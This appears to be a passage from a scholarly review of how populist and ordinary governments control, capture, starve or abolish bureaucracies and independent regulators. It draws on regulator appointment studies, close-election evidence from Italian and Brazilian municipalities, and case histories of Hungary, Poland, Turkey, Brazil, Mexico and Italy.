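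A single national score also hides differences between agencies. If a government takes over the broadcasting regulator, leaves the medicines agency alone and gives the competition authority more money, the country's score might hardly change. The score also combines ministries with regulators. The best cross-country data on regulators alone come from Western Europe and were not collected to study populism.

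### Who gets the top posts at independent regulators

*The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) found that regulators with strong legal protection had more party loyalists at the top than those with weaker protection. The study covered about 700 appointments of chief executives, deputies and board members at more than 100 regulators in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013. Ennser-Jedenastik searched biographies, party records and news reports for appointees' ties to a party in government. These ties included having held public or party office, stood for election, worked for a party politician or joined the party.

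He scored formal independence only on the legal rules for appointing and dismissing an agency's leaders. Among the fifth of appointees whose agencies had the least independence, 14 per cent had ties to a governing party. The share was 20 to 22 per cent in the middle three-fifths and 35 per cent in the fifth whose agencies had the most independence.

The pattern remained after Ennser-Jedenastik adjusted for the agency's size and age, the rule of law, the type of post and differences between countries. For an otherwise typical appointment, the estimated chance that the government chose an ally was 3 per cent at the least independent agency and 26 per cent at the most independent. The odds of an ally being chosen were almost three times as high for chief executives as for other senior posts.

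His explanation is that politicians use appointments to make up for the control they have given away. A minister who cannot give an agency orders has a stronger reason than one who can to put someone who already agrees with the government in charge. Politicians may also prefer to reward supporters with posts at independent agencies because the public watches these agencies less closely, or countries with a tradition of party appointments may need stronger laws to reassure investors. This last explanation cannot account for the whole pattern, which also appears among agencies in the same country.

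The figures do not show that the allies were incompetent or followed party instructions. A former minister may know the industry well and judge it independently. Ennser-Jedenastik points out that such appointments can help an elected government carry out its programme. He also warns that such a correlation can hardly ever establish a cause. Some appointees probably had party ties that left no public trace.

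### How long agency heads last

Formal independence seems to do more for people who already hold a post. In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) collected the terms of 321 chief executives at 87 West European regulators. They estimated each agency's actual independence from its vulnerability and turnover. Vulnerability is the share of changes of government that are followed by a change of chief executive within six months. Turnover is one divided by the average number of years a chief executive stays. At Greece's financial markets regulator, one of five changes of government led to a new head, which gives a vulnerability of 0.2. That was in 2004, when the new government replaced the entire board.

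Hanretty and Koop found that agencies with more formal independence also had more actual independence by this measure. The rule of law and the number of political actors who must agree to a decision also mattered. Martino Maggetti's study of 16 regulators found that legal protection was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Both findings can be true, because legal protection can make independence more likely on average even if many individual agencies don't fit the pattern.

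Formal independence matters most when the government changes. In a 2015 study, Ennser-Jedenastik found that it protected agency heads with ties to the opposition, while at less independent agencies such ties made them more likely to lose their posts. Together with his findings on appointments, this means a government has more reason to place an ally in a well-protected post, and its successor will find that ally harder to remove. This is good for continuity but also helps the earlier government lock in its preferences.

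A long term does not prove that an agency head is independent, however, because heads who do what ministers want also tend to stay. To check for this, Hanretty and Koop looked at the 26 executives who had served for at least 12 years. Eighteen ran agencies where no change of government had quickly led to a new head, and the careers of the others gave no sign of obedience. Valfrid Paulsson, for instance, who ran Sweden's environmental agency for longer than anyone else in the data ran a regulator, successfully opposed a government plan to dam a river. This is reassuring about West European regulators in that period, but assuming that long-serving heads are independent would be less safe under a populist who keeps only the officials who comply. The table compares how the different measures would treat four ways of controlling an agency.

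| What the government does | Vulnerability | Turnover | Share of party allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses the head four months after an election | Rises | Usually rises | Rises if the successor is an ally |
| Waits three years, then declines to renew the head's term | No change | May rise | Rises if the successor is an ally |
| Appoints an ally, who serves a full six-year term | No change | Stays low | Rises |
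| Keeps a non-partisan head who gives ministers what they want | No change | Stays low | No change |

None of these measures would detect the last case, the feigned loyalty that Morelli and Sasso's model predicts, or a budget cut that leaves the agency's head in place. Measures of formal independence can also miss the risk of budget cuts. Hanretty and Koop found that rules about who funds an agency and controls its budget had little connection with its other legal protections, so an agency can score well overall and still depend on ministers for its money.

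### Political control by governments that are not populist

Hardly any of the governments in these studies of regulators were populist. In the 16 countries and 18 years that Ennser-Jedenastik covers, the only leader on Funke and colleagues' list is Silvio Berlusconi of Italy. Ordinary parties of the left and right led the other governments, which made the great majority of the appointments.

These governments also got rid of regulators they found inconvenient. After Labour returned to power in Britain in 1997, it waited three years for several regulators' terms to end and then declined to reappoint them. One was the head of the Office of Fair Trading, and some observers said he was really dropped for refusing politically inspired demands for inquiries. Hanretty and Koop also report that Portugal's government did not reappoint the chairman of the competition authority after he argued with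 ministers over his aggressive treatment of former state-owned utilities.

This kind of control fits the finding by Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni that politicians rarely take powers back from agencies permanently. A government that can choose an agency's next head may even prefer the agency to be powerful.

A high share of party allies is not enough to show that a populist has treated regulators unusually, because the share varies widely between countries. Half of the appointees in Austria had ties to governing parties, as did 41 per cent in France and 32 per cent in Germany, but none did in Denmark or Finland. A populist who gave a third of these posts to allies would therefore be unusual in Denmark but not in Germany. Italy's figure was 27 per cent, although it covers every Italian government in the period and not only Berlusconi's.

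## Close elections and changes of government inside one country

Municipalities in one country are easier to compare than whole countries, because they share the same laws, taxes and civil service rules, and there are thousands of them. But a town that elects a populist may already have been in trouble, so its later problems may have started before the populist took office. Comparing towns where the vote was nearly tied helps with this, because chance largely decides who governs them.

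### How a close-election comparison works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether populist mayors drive out senior officials. She collects data from towns where a populist ran for mayor and sorts the towns by whether the populist won.

| Populist's result | Senior officials who leave each year |
|---|---|
| Lost by 21 points | 10% |
| Lost by 11 points | 14% |
| Lost by 1 point | 18% |
| Won by 1 point | 23% |
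| Won by 11 points | 27% |
| Won by 21 points | 31% |

On average, 27 per cent of senior officials leave in towns where the populist won and 14 per cent in towns where he lost. But departures rise with the populist's vote even among the towns he lost, perhaps because poorer towns are more likely to vote for populists and also struggle to keep staff. If the researcher extends the trend in each group of towns to an exact tie, she gets 18.4 per cent without a populist mayor and 22.6 per cent with one. The estimated effect of electing the populist is therefore about 4 points, and most of the 13-point difference in averages comes from other differences between the towns.

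The method, which statisticians call regression discontinuity, works only if towns where a populist narrowly won are otherwise like towns where one narrowly lost. Researchers check this by comparing data on the towns from before the election. The jump also includes the effects of any other differences between populist candidates and their rivals, such as inexperience if populists in close races are usually newcomers.

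### Populist mayors in Italy

*A Costly Commitment*, by Luca Bellodi, Massimo Morelli and Matia Vannoni, applies this method to Italian municipalities from 1998 to 2020. Italians elect their mayors directly. The mayor has most influence over the municipality's managers, the senior officials who run its finances, staff and services. About a fifth of managers have temporary contracts, which the mayor can end freely. The mayor can dismiss the others only for serious failures, but can encourage them to leave by giving them lesser duties.

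The list of populist parties comes from PopuList, a database that more than eighty academics review. The list includes the League, the Five Star Movement, Brothers of Italy, two minor parties and, until 2018, Silvio Berlusconi's parties. Candidates count as populist if any of these parties supports them. The sample contains 7,897 elections in which one populist faced at least one other candidate, and populists won 2,164 of them. The League backed about three-fifths of the populist candidates and the Five Star Movement about a tenth.

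The table gives the main results and two checks. The first check is the gap between the same two groups of municipalities in the years before the election, which should be close to zero. The second tests for jumps at 46 false winning lines, such as a margin of 10 points, where the winner does not change and jumps should be rare.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of electing a populist | Gap before the election | False lines with a jump |
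|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers joining or leaving each year, as a share of all managers | 23% | +13 points | −3 points | 9% |
| Contracts with cost overruns | 9% | +5.3 points | +1.2 points | 11% |
| Managers with a university degree | 44% | −13.1 points | −9.6 points | 30% |
| Unpaid bills cleared for each new one | 1.03 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 28% |

The turnover result looks the most secure. Turnover rose by more than half of its average, with arrivals and departures each adding about 6 points, and the result passed both checks. Turnover fell slightly among junior staff, over whom mayors have little control. This suggests that the mayors' decisions, rather than a general wish to leave, caused the change.

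The records also give a reason for each departure. Bellodi and colleagues classed dismissals, ended contracts and compulsory retirements as forced, and resignations and transfers to other public bodies as voluntary. Forced departures rose under populist mayors, but voluntary ones did not. The largest rise was in departures for "other reasons", which make up almost two-fifths of all departures and could include either kind. About three-quarters of the forced departures were retirements at the age limit, and there were only 60 outright dismissals in the whole country in 19 years. The evidence suggests that populist mayors pushed managers out, but much of the increase remains unexplained.

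The fall in graduates is much less convincing than its size suggests. Before the election, the share of managers with degrees was already 9.6 points lower in municipalities where a populist would narrowly win than in those where one would narrowly lose. Most of the 13.1-point difference may therefore have existed before the populist took office. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one leaves 3.5 points, but this is only a rough guess because the two estimates cover different years and elections. There are also few managers to count, since only 15 per cent of municipalities have any and half of those have four or fewer. In a municipality with four, replacing one graduate with a non-graduate lowers the share by 25 points.

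The figures for cost overruns come from 1.25 million contracts signed since 2012. A contract counts as an overrun if the municipality paid more than the agreed price. The effect falls to about 4 points if only overruns of more than 5 or 10 per cent count, or if the researchers do not adjust for differences between municipalities. The main estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 10.8 points.

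The study does not show that contracts went over budget because the mayors had lost their best managers. Overruns rose by 10 points in municipalities with fewer than about 8,600 inhabitants and by only 2 points in larger ones, though that difference could be due to chance. The smaller municipalities have few managers or none, so replacing managers cannot explain much of the increase there. Bellodi and colleagues suggest that mayors of small towns meet less resistance because they have smaller councils and fewer officials. Overruns also rose by 18.5 points in central and southern Italy and hardly at all in the north, while the effect on turnover was similar in both areas.

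In an earlier version of the study, *The Costs of Populism for the Bureaucracy and Government Performance*, Bellodi, Morelli and Vannoni (2021) counted only the League, the Five Star Movement and Brothers of Italy as populist. They found larger effects where municipal staff were better educated, as predicted by the theory that populists replace experts because experts resist them. Populist mayors and their councils also passed more resolutions. The researchers think they may do this to look busy when the administration can no longer carry out much of what it is told to do.

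### Changes of party in Brazil

A new mayor of any party may want new staff. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares Brazilian municipalities where the mayor's party, whichever it was, narrowly lost the 2008 or 2012 election with those where it narrowly held on. A new party brought in new people across several public services, in junior as well as senior posts.

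The effects were clearest in schools. Brazilian municipalities run about two-thirds of primary schools, and politicians choose around 60 per cent of the headmasters. About a third of the teachers work on contracts without job security. In the 2018 version of the study, Akhtari and colleagues report that a change of party raised the share of schools with a new headmaster by 28 percentage points, which is about two-thirds of the average share. The share of teachers new to their school rose by 11 points, and the share with a degree fell by 7.3 points.

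A year after the election, test scores were 0.08 standard deviations lower among fourth-graders and 0.05 lower among eighth-graders. These differences are roughly a third the size of the gains from successful reforms such as smaller classes. Before the election, fourth-grade scores had been almost the same in the two groups of municipalities, with a gap of 0.015 that Akhtari and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reran the analysis and reproduced the main results with minor differences.

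Schools that the municipality does not run saw no significant change in headmasters or test scores when the mayor's party changed. A local recession or a rise in crime would have affected their pupils too, which suggests that such shocks did not cause the fall in municipal schools' scores. Municipal spending on education did not fall. Teachers and headmasters in the municipal schools reported less training and less cooperation among staff. The new staff's weaker qualifications could explain only part of the fall in scores, so the disruption probably contributed.

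The results were similar whether the winning party was on the left or the right. But the winners may not be responsible for all of the damage. Toral (2024) argues in *Turnover* that governments also reshuffle staff and disrupt services between losing an election and leaving office.

### American officials who disagree with the president

A change of government can also affect the work of officials who keep their jobs, as Spenkuch and colleagues found among American procurement officers. The published version of their study matches 15,187 officers to voter registration records and covers about 1.08 million non-defence contracts for services and building work between 2004 and 2019.

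Overruns averaged 18.6 per cent of a contract's value, and a mismatch between the officer's party and the president's added about 1 percentage point. This made overruns about 6 per cent larger, compared with 8 per cent in the 2021 version of the study. The chance of any overrun also rose by 1 percentage point, from an average of 23.5 per cent. Most of the effect came from contracts worth over $25,000, where an officer's own effort probably matters more.

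Dismissals cannot explain this result, because the comparison follows the same people over time and the party balance of the career civil service barely changed when the other party won the presidency. Mismatched officers did not get more contracts or harder ones, and good results mattered no less for their promotions. The evidence for low morale comes from staff surveys, in which federal employees in groups with many Democrats reported more effort and a stronger attachment to their agency's mission when a Democrat was president. This evidence is indirect because the surveys do not record respondents' party.

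The effect was about the same size when Barack Obama succeeded George W. Bush as when Donald Trump succeeded Obama. By this measure, a populist president demoralised officials from the other party about as much as an ordinary president did, at least up to 2019.

### How much of the Italian effect comes from populism

Low morale could explain only a small part of the rise in Italian cost overruns. Based on the American figures, if every procurement official in a town went from agreeing with the mayor to disagreeing, 1 more contract in 100 would have an overrun. The Italian study found about 5 more in 100. The real effect of morale would probably be even smaller, since a populist victory pleases some officials and disappoints others. Morale also cannot explain why more managers came and went, because the American officers stayed in their posts.

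An ordinary change of mayor does not appear to be the main explanation for the turnover in Italy, although the Brazilian increase was large. Brazil's figures compare new governments with old ones, while Italy's compare populist winners with non-populist winners, and both groups include many new mayors. The populist winners were only 12 percentage points less likely to be incumbents. If replacing an incumbent raised turnover by 28 points, as a new party did for Brazilian headmasters, this difference would account for about 3 of the 13 points (0.12 × 28). The same calculation with Brazilian teachers' degrees explains about 1 point of the fall in Italian graduates. These figures are rough because the two countries measure turnover differently.

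Bellodi and colleagues tested this directly by leaving out re-elected mayors, and then also new mayors whose parties had supported the previous mayor. The effects remained. But this test weakens the close-election comparison. Suppose a populist challenger faces a non-populist incumbent. If the populist narrowly wins, the town stays in the sample, but if he narrowly loses, it drops out. The remaining towns where populists narrowly won are therefore no longer as similar to those where they narrowly lost. The result still makes it less likely that having a new mayor explains all of the effects.

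Even if most of the effect comes from electing populist candidates, their populism may not be the cause. Apart from the Five Star Movement, all the main populist parties in the study are on the right. The researchers reclassified each right-wing party in turn as non-populist, and then both of Berlusconi's parties together. The effects kept the same direction and nearly the same statistical strength. So no single right-wing party produced the results alone, but the researchers acknowledge they cannot fully separate populism from right-wing politics. Populist parties may also choose weaker candidates or have fewer experienced people to appoint, and either could raise costs even without hostility to experts.

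The Brazilian evidence shows that this kind of damage does not require populism. Where politicians can replace the people who run public services, ordinary parties do so on a large scale, and the services get worse. The Italian study provides reasonable evidence that populist mayors replace more senior officials than their rivals would, and weaker evidence that they make the remaining administration less educated.

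### From town halls to national regulators

A national leader with a majority may be able to rewrite civil service law, appoint judges and abolish an agency, none of which a mayor can do. Partly for this reason, Bellodi and colleagues called Italian municipalities a conservative test in their 2021 paper, meaning that the effects should be larger at higher levels of government. This is plausible but not certain, because national leaders often depend on coalition partners, and the press and organised interest groups watch them more closely than they watch a small-town mayor. In the published study, Bellodi and colleagues expect their findings to apply mainly where the executive is strong and has wide responsibilities.

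Municipal managers also differ from regulators because their job is to carry out the mayor's decisions. It is therefore fairly normal for a mayor to want a manager he trusts, whereas a regulator's job includes making some decisions that the government dislikes. The share of staff with university degrees would also be a poor measure of damage to a regulator, because it would not change if a government replaced a drug regulator's pharmacologists with loyal lawyers.

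Finally, places with close races may not be typical. The Italian estimates rely on elections that the populist won or lost by less than about 6 to 13 points, depending on the outcome measured. A populist who wins by 30 points may feel freer to replace officials, or may face less resistance and have less need to. This is a smaller concern in Brazil, where about 40 per cent of the municipalities in the sample had margins under 9 points. Akhtari and colleagues also found a sharp rise in new headmasters after a change of party across all municipalities, including those without close races.

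## Case studies of Hungary, Poland, Turkey, Brazil and Mexico

Some scholars expect expert agencies to survive even a hostile national government. A law may protect an official's term, a court may enforce that law, a treaty may require the country to keep the agency, and regulators abroad may support it. Yesilkagit and colleagues expect foreign networks to restrain populists to some extent, but note that populist governments often try to cut agencies' ties to these networks.

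The histories of five countries give a rough idea of how long such obstacles can delay a government. Italy is a useful sixth case because populists governed there for years and the national administration hardly changed. Case histories show the order of events, which the statistics mostly leave out, but we cannot learn from them what a different government would have done in the same place.

### Hungary

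Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution. The new government started with personnel changes. According to György Hajnal and Zsolt Boda's chapter on Hungary in *Democratic backsliding and public administration*, it replaced almost everyone in the top four levels of the central bureaucracy. It also put party loyalists in charge of the media authority and the tax office.

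Hungary's civil service was already weak. In 2006 a Socialist-Liberal government had abolished the post of permanent state secretary, the senior official who was supposed to stay when ministers changed, and many experienced administrators had left. Even before that, parties had usually treated the post as a political appointment.

Hungary's Constitutional Court ruled that the state could not dismiss civil servants without giving a reason. In 2011 parliament responded by adding grounds for dismissal, which included a lack of loyalty and a failure to share a superior's values. The ruling did little to protect officials, because a government with a constitutional majority could write the rule it wanted.

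Hajnal and Boda interviewed 22 senior officials who had worked in the central administration both before and after 2010. Anyone still in such a post had to be acceptable to the government, so the sample probably leans in its favour, which makes the officials' complaints more believable. They described a ministry where staff check job candidates' Facebook pages for signs of sympathy with the opposition, and where officials can no longer object to a decision in writing. One official estimated annual staff turnover at about 20 per cent in a ministry and 30 per cent in the regional administration.

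Several officials also thought the administration had become much faster, and gave online cash registers, a system for tracking road freight and the fence on the southern border as examples. But the quality of decisions suffered. Officials who feared dismissal passed every choice upwards, and one remembered a cabinet meeting with 400 items on the agenda. Ten of the 22 officials said that disorder had grown since 2010. Hajnal and Boda found no sabotage and almost no resistance, as officials either did as they were told or left.

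EU membership restrained the Hungarian government less than one might expect. Only a few units in the administration dealt with the EU, and the central government watched them closely. EU money even encouraged centralisation, because whoever controlled the ministries could decide who received it. Much of it went to businesses close to the government.

EU law protected some independent bodies, but slowly. At the end of 2011, Hungary abolished the office of its data protection commissioner, almost three years before his term ended, and gave the work to a new authority. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in April 2014 that this was illegal. By then his term had only a few months left, and he never got the post back. In 2022, twelve years after the first dismissals, the EU also began freezing billions of euros in payments to Hungary.

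### Competition authorities in Hungary and Poland

Competition authorities, which review mergers and punish cartels, are a good test of the resilience argument because EU law requires every member state to have one. In the *Institutions* chapter of *Populism and Antitrust*, Bernatt (2022) describes how populist governments affect these agencies. Appointments become political, leaders change, experienced staff leave and funding is short. The agency may also put consumer protection ahead of its other work, and the courts that review its decisions may lose their independence and expertise. All of this can happen without the government abolishing the agency or amending competition law.

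The Hungarian government could also bypass the agency, because the competition law lets ministers exempt a merger from review by declaring it of national strategic importance. They did this in 2018, when owners friendly to the government combined more than 400 media outlets in a single foundation.

Cseres (2026), a professor of competition law in Amsterdam, argues in the opinion piece *A rendszerváltásnak a Gazdasági Versenyhivatalig is el kell érnie* that Hungary's competition authority, the GVH, stayed formally independent under Orbán while competition policy mattered less and less in its work. Other evidence supports this argument. *A Gazdasági Versenyhivatal középvezetői felszólították az elnökét és a helyetteseit* (Herczeg, 2026) reports that Csaba Balázs Rigó, who became president of the GVH in 2020, had been a Fidesz councillor for eight years and later the government's commissioner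 in Zala county. In April 2026 the GVH dismissed an employee, Zombor Berezvai, who had said publicly that superiors stopped an inquiry before the election and rewrote findings that were awkward for the government.

Poland's competition authority had less legal protection. When the Law and Justice party (PiS) came to power in 2015, the prime minister could dismiss the authority's president at any time, and the new government replaced him within months. In 2021 the authority let the state-controlled oil company Orlen buy a large group of regional newspapers. A court suspended the deal while it considered an appeal by the national ombudsman, which it dismissed in 2022.

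### Poland

PiS had a majority but not the two-thirds it needed to change the constitution, which requires a professional and politically neutral civil service. It therefore passed ordinary laws instead. According to Stanisław Mazur's chapter on Poland in *Democratic backsliding and public administration*, an act of 30 December 2015 ended the contracts of senior civil servants and abolished open competition for their posts, so ministers could appoint whomever they liked. The act also abolished the Civil Service Council and no longer required the head of the civil service to have experience in government administration.

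By the end of 2017, parliament had passed 37 laws that each reorganised some part of the administration and replaced people there. A typical law cut short an official's term, or abolished a board and created a new one. Together these laws removed at least 11,368 people, about 6,773 of them managers or board members. State employment nevertheless rose, especially among managers, and 290 of the 560 people in the prime minister's office were heads, advisers or directors.

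Mazur helped modernise the Polish administration before PiS came to power, so he is judging a government that undid work he supported. He still concedes that PiS governed fairly effectively, because its appointees were loyal and determined to carry out its programme. This agrees with what the Hungarian officials said about speed. Loyal officials can evidently deliver a policy that the leader has already chosen, but neither chapter measures whether the policies worked.

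Adam Bodnar, the ombudsman from 2015, often criticised the government, but he was harder to remove because the constitution protected his term. Parliament cut his funding instead, and the government gave a deputy justice minister a human rights brief that overlapped with his. Replacing him when his term ended was also difficult, because the appointment needed the consent of the Senate, which PiS lost control of in 2019. The Senate rejected several candidates before both houses agreed on an independent lawyer in 2021.

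EU law gave Polish judges much more protection than it gave Polish officials. In 2018 PiS lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges, which would have forced many of them out. The EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the change, and within months parliament passed a law that reinstated them. The thousands of officials removed by the reorganisation laws had no comparable remedy, because EU law protects the independence of courts and certain regulators but mostly leaves the ordinary civil service to member states.

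### Turkey

Turkey set up many of its independent regulators around the time of its 2000–2001 financial crisis, when it needed loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A 2001 law gave the central bank freedom to set interest rates. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won power in 2002 and left most of this system in place for years, while the IMF programme and hopes of joining the EU gave it reasons to.

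The Turkish government took back the regulators' powers gradually. In August 2011 a decree let ministers inspect all the activities of the regulators attached to their ministries. After the attempted coup of July 2016, emergency decrees dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. In 2018 Turkey changed to an executive presidency, and the president gained control over most senior appointments, including that of the central bank governor. The regulators kept their names and much of their formal structure, which is why Yesilkagit and colleagues describe them as subordinated or sidelined.

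Erdoğan believed, against the view of nearly all economists, that high interest rates cause inflation. He dismissed one central bank governor in July 2019 for refusing to cut rates and another in November 2020. The next governor, Naci Ağbal, lost his post in March 2021, two days after he raised the main rate to 19 per cent. Under his successor, the bank cut the rate to 14 per cent by the end of that year. The lira lost more than 40 per cent of its value against the dollar in 2021, and annual inflation passed 85 per cent in October 2022.

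Economic pressure, rather than a court or treaty, eventually stopped this. After winning re-election in May 2023, Erdoğan appointed a finance minister whom investors trusted, and the central bank raised its rate from 8.5 to 50 per cent within ten months. Markets had reacted badly to the policy from the start, so their pressure took about two years to change it. The reversal did not restore the bank's independence, since the president could still dismiss the governor.

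This kind of pressure is more likely to work in the case of a central bank, because traders react to its decisions within minutes. Few other regulators are watched so closely. Yesilkagit and colleagues warn against assuming that what happens to central banks will also happen to other agencies.

### Brazil

Jair Bolsonaro became president of Brazil in January 2019. *Bureaucracy Reconsidered*, an essay by the Brazilian scholar Gabriela Lotta in The Ideas Letter, says that he fired some 3,500 civil servants three days into his term and went on replacing experienced officials with loyalists. Brazilian presidents can freely fill thousands of posts, and a new government usually changes many of them. Career officials have tenure, which Bolsonaro proposed in 2020 to end for new recruits in many posts, but Congress did not pass the plan while he was in office.

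Bolsonaro's best-known target was IBAMA, the federal agency that enforces environmental law and fines people for illegal logging and mining. Before taking office, he announced that he would merge the environment ministry into the agriculture ministry, but he dropped the idea after objections, including warnings from farm exporters, who feared losing foreign customers. IBAMA therefore kept its legal powers, and the government weakened it from within.

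In February 2019 Brazil's environment minister, Ricardo Salles, dismissed 21 of the 27 state superintendents of IBAMA, the federal environmental agency, in one day. Many of the posts stayed empty for months. He put officers from São Paulo's military police in senior positions, including director of inspections. In April 2020 the agency removed that director after a television broadcast of inspectors destroying illegal miners' equipment on indigenous land, and the two career officials who ran the operations soon lost their posts too. In May the government put the army in charge of fighting deforestation in the Amazon, with IBAMA under its coordination.

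The government also made the fines harder to collect. An April 2019 decree offered every offender a conciliation hearing before they had to pay, but officials held hardly any hearings in the first year, so thousands of cases stalled. The number of fines fell by about a third in 2019.

Some of IBAMA's weakness predated Bolsonaro. The agency had about 1,600 field inspectors in 2009 and only about 780 ten years later. Most of that decline happened under the ordinary governments before his, which did not replace inspectors who retired. The shortage of staff probably made his interference more damaging.

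Brazil's courts and career staff resisted more than Hungary's did. In May 2021 a Supreme Court judge suspended IBAMA's president during an investigation into illegal timber exports, and Salles resigned the next month. The Ideas Letter describes a health ministry official who reported in 2021 that political appointees were pressing him to approve an overpriced vaccine purchase. His complaint led to a major investigation. He was able to speak out partly because he had tenure, whereas a Hungarian official in the same position could have lost his post for disloyalty. But the court acted more than two years after the superintendents had gone, and no ruling could make up for the inspections IBAMA had not carried out in the meantime.

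### Mexico

Andrés Manuel López Obrador, Mexico's president from 2018 to 2024, denounced a "golden bureaucracy" and used the language of austerity to justify cuts that he made at his own discretion. Dussauge-Laguna, in *How populists damage governments*, calls this "doublespeak". López Obrador also gave civilian tasks to the army and created parallel structures for his favourite projects. Dussauge-Laguna judges that the administration became more obedient and less capable. The essay dates from López Obrador's time in office and offers few figures to support this assessment.

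An early law in Mexico barred public employees from earning more than the president. Several autonomous bodies, including the competition and telecommunications regulators, challenged it in court and won temporary protection for their salaries. In February 2019 the head of the energy regulator criticised the president's candidates for its board. The government announced an investigation into him within days, and he resigned in June. After the Senate rejected the candidates twice, the president appointed them himself, as the law allowed.

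The government left seats empty at other bodies. López Obrador stopped nominating commissioners to the competition authority, which for a time had four members instead of seven. The Supreme Court ordered him to make nominations. The institute that enforced the public's right to information lost its quorum in 2023 because the Senate, where the president's allies had a majority, did not fill its vacancies. The Court let it meet with four members. The competition authority also won a lawsuit against the government's electricity policy in 2021. For about five years, then, the constitution and the courts provided much of the protection that the resilience argument predicts.

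That protection depended on the government lacking the votes to change the constitution. In February 2024 López Obrador proposed to abolish the autonomous bodies. His party and its allies won a very large majority that June, and his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, took up the plan when she became president in October. Congress approved it in November, and the reform took effect in December. It abolished seven bodies:

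| Abolished body | Who took over the work |
|---|---|
| Access to information institute | The anti-corruption ministry |
| Competition commission | A new competition commission attached to the economy ministry |
| Telecommunications institute | A new commission within the government's digital agency |
| Energy regulator | A new commission under the energy ministry |
| Oil and gas regulator | The energy ministry |
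| Council that evaluated social policy | The national statistics institute, which is still autonomous |
| Commission that evaluated schools | The education ministry |

The agencies could no longer rely on the courts, because Congress had replaced the appointment of judges with elections in September and barred legal challenges to constitutional amendments at the end of October. Only foreign treaties still offered some protection. Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada contains commitments on competition and telecommunications regulators, and legislators changed the original plan to give the new competition commission technical independence and its own legal identity. Sheinbaum chose the last president of the old commission to lead the new one. No such treaty covered transparency or social policy. The government took over the transparency work directly, but the evaluation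 of social policy went to another autonomous body.

Supporters of the reform argued that the old bodies were expensive, duplicated the work of ministries and had often served private companies. The governing coalition had also announced the plan before voters gave it a majority, so the democratic case for control is stronger in Mexico than in Brazil, where Bolsonaro left the environmental laws in force but weakened the agency that enforced them.

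### Italy

Italy had populist governments under Silvio Berlusconi for most of the 2000s and a populist coalition of the Five Star Movement and the League in 2018–2019. In *Democratic backsliding and public administration*, Fabrizio Di Mascio, Alessandro Natalini and Edoardo Ongaro examine the national administration under these governments up to 2019 and find far more talk than action. Berlusconi's ministers attacked officials they considered lazy and promised to pay the best ones more, but the bonuses lost their funding in the financial crisis. The Five Star Movement had campaigned to cut the pay of top officials but did not pursue this in office.

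Political weakness is part of the explanation. Quarrelling coalition partners blocked each other's plans, and the parties had few people who understood the administration well enough to change it. Trade unions could threaten to challenge badly drafted reforms in court. The government also needed some officials too much to fight them. The Five Star Movement distrusted the finance ministry's accounting department, which controls public spending, but the department's expertise helped the government reassure lenders and negotiate with the EU. Its senior posts still went to people promoted from within.

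The administration survived without open resistance. Di Mascio and his co-authors describe an old bargain in which senior officials kept their posts and good salaries and left policy to the politicians. Officials often responded to a reform by doing very little about it. That kept the institutions stable, but it is very different from independent experts telling a minister an unwelcome truth.

The exception was the fight against corruption. Italy created its first anti-corruption agency in 2003, after criticism from the OECD. Berlusconi's government gave it little money and a narrow remit, and it closed in 2008. A successor set up in 2009 also lacked resources. Centrist governments strengthened it after 2012, and Raffaele Cantone, a former anti-Mafia prosecutor, led it from 2014. The 2018 coalition then curbed its powers over public contracts at the League's insistence, to speed up building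 projects. Cantone warned that this would increase corruption, and resigned in 2019.

This history seems to conflict with Bellodi and colleagues' finding that populist mayors in Italy replaced more of their senior managers, but both may be right. A directly elected mayor doesn't answer to coalition partners as an Italian prime minister does, and municipal managers lack the powerful networks of the national corps. A study of a few national governments could also easily miss a difference that shows up across thousands of municipal elections.

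### When governments capture, starve or abolish an agency

How these governments treated an agency seems to have depended mostly on whether it had powers the leader wanted to use and what the leader would lose by getting rid of it.

| Agency | Useful to the government? | Main obstacle to abolition | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey's central bank | Yes, it sets interest rates | Investors' reaction | Capture |
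| Hungary's competition authority | Yes, it rules on mergers | EU law requires one | Capture |
| Poland's ombudsman | No | Constitution | Budget cuts and a rival office |
| IBAMA in Brazil | No | Exporters' and foreign buyers' reaction | Capture of the top posts and weaker enforcement |
| Mexico's autonomous bodies before 2024 | Mostly no | Constitution and courts | Vacancies and pay cuts |
| The same bodies after the 2024 election | Mostly no | Trade treaty, for some | Abolition |

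Governments captured agencies whose decisions they could use, even when they had the votes to abolish those agencies. Orbán kept the competition authority although he had a constitutional majority for most of his time in power. Agencies that mainly criticised or obstructed the government were more likely to lose funding or members, and leaders abolished such agencies when they had enough votes and little else to fear. Few governments ever have a majority as large as the one Mexico's government gained in 2024, which may help explain why Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni found so few lasting reversals.

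IBAMA only partly fits the scheme. The government had little use for its enforcement powers, yet it took over the senior posts as well as letting the agency weaken. Capture can evidently also be a way to make an agency do less. The scheme also comes from the few cases it describes, and it is easy to decide in hindsight that an agency was useful. A fairer test would be to predict how agencies in another country were treated before looking at what happened to them.

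The resilience argument is strongest where the protection came from outside the government's reach. Constitutional rules delayed Mexico's government for about five years and Poland's for as long as it was in power, but they gave almost no protection in Hungary. Treaties mainly helped a few kinds of agency, and often came too late to help the person who had lost the post. These cases offer the least evidence that professional networks held governments back. Hungary left the Open Government Partnership, an international transparency network, in 2016.

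### Restoration after populist rule

*Conclusions* (Bauer, Peters and colleagues, 2021) warns that populists in government are not bound to fail and may become entrenched. In Mexico, the party that abolished the autonomous bodies still held the presidency after the reform, and in Turkey, Erdoğan himself reversed the interest rate policy. Of the five countries, only Brazil, Poland and Hungary have had a government that set out to repair the damage its predecessor did.

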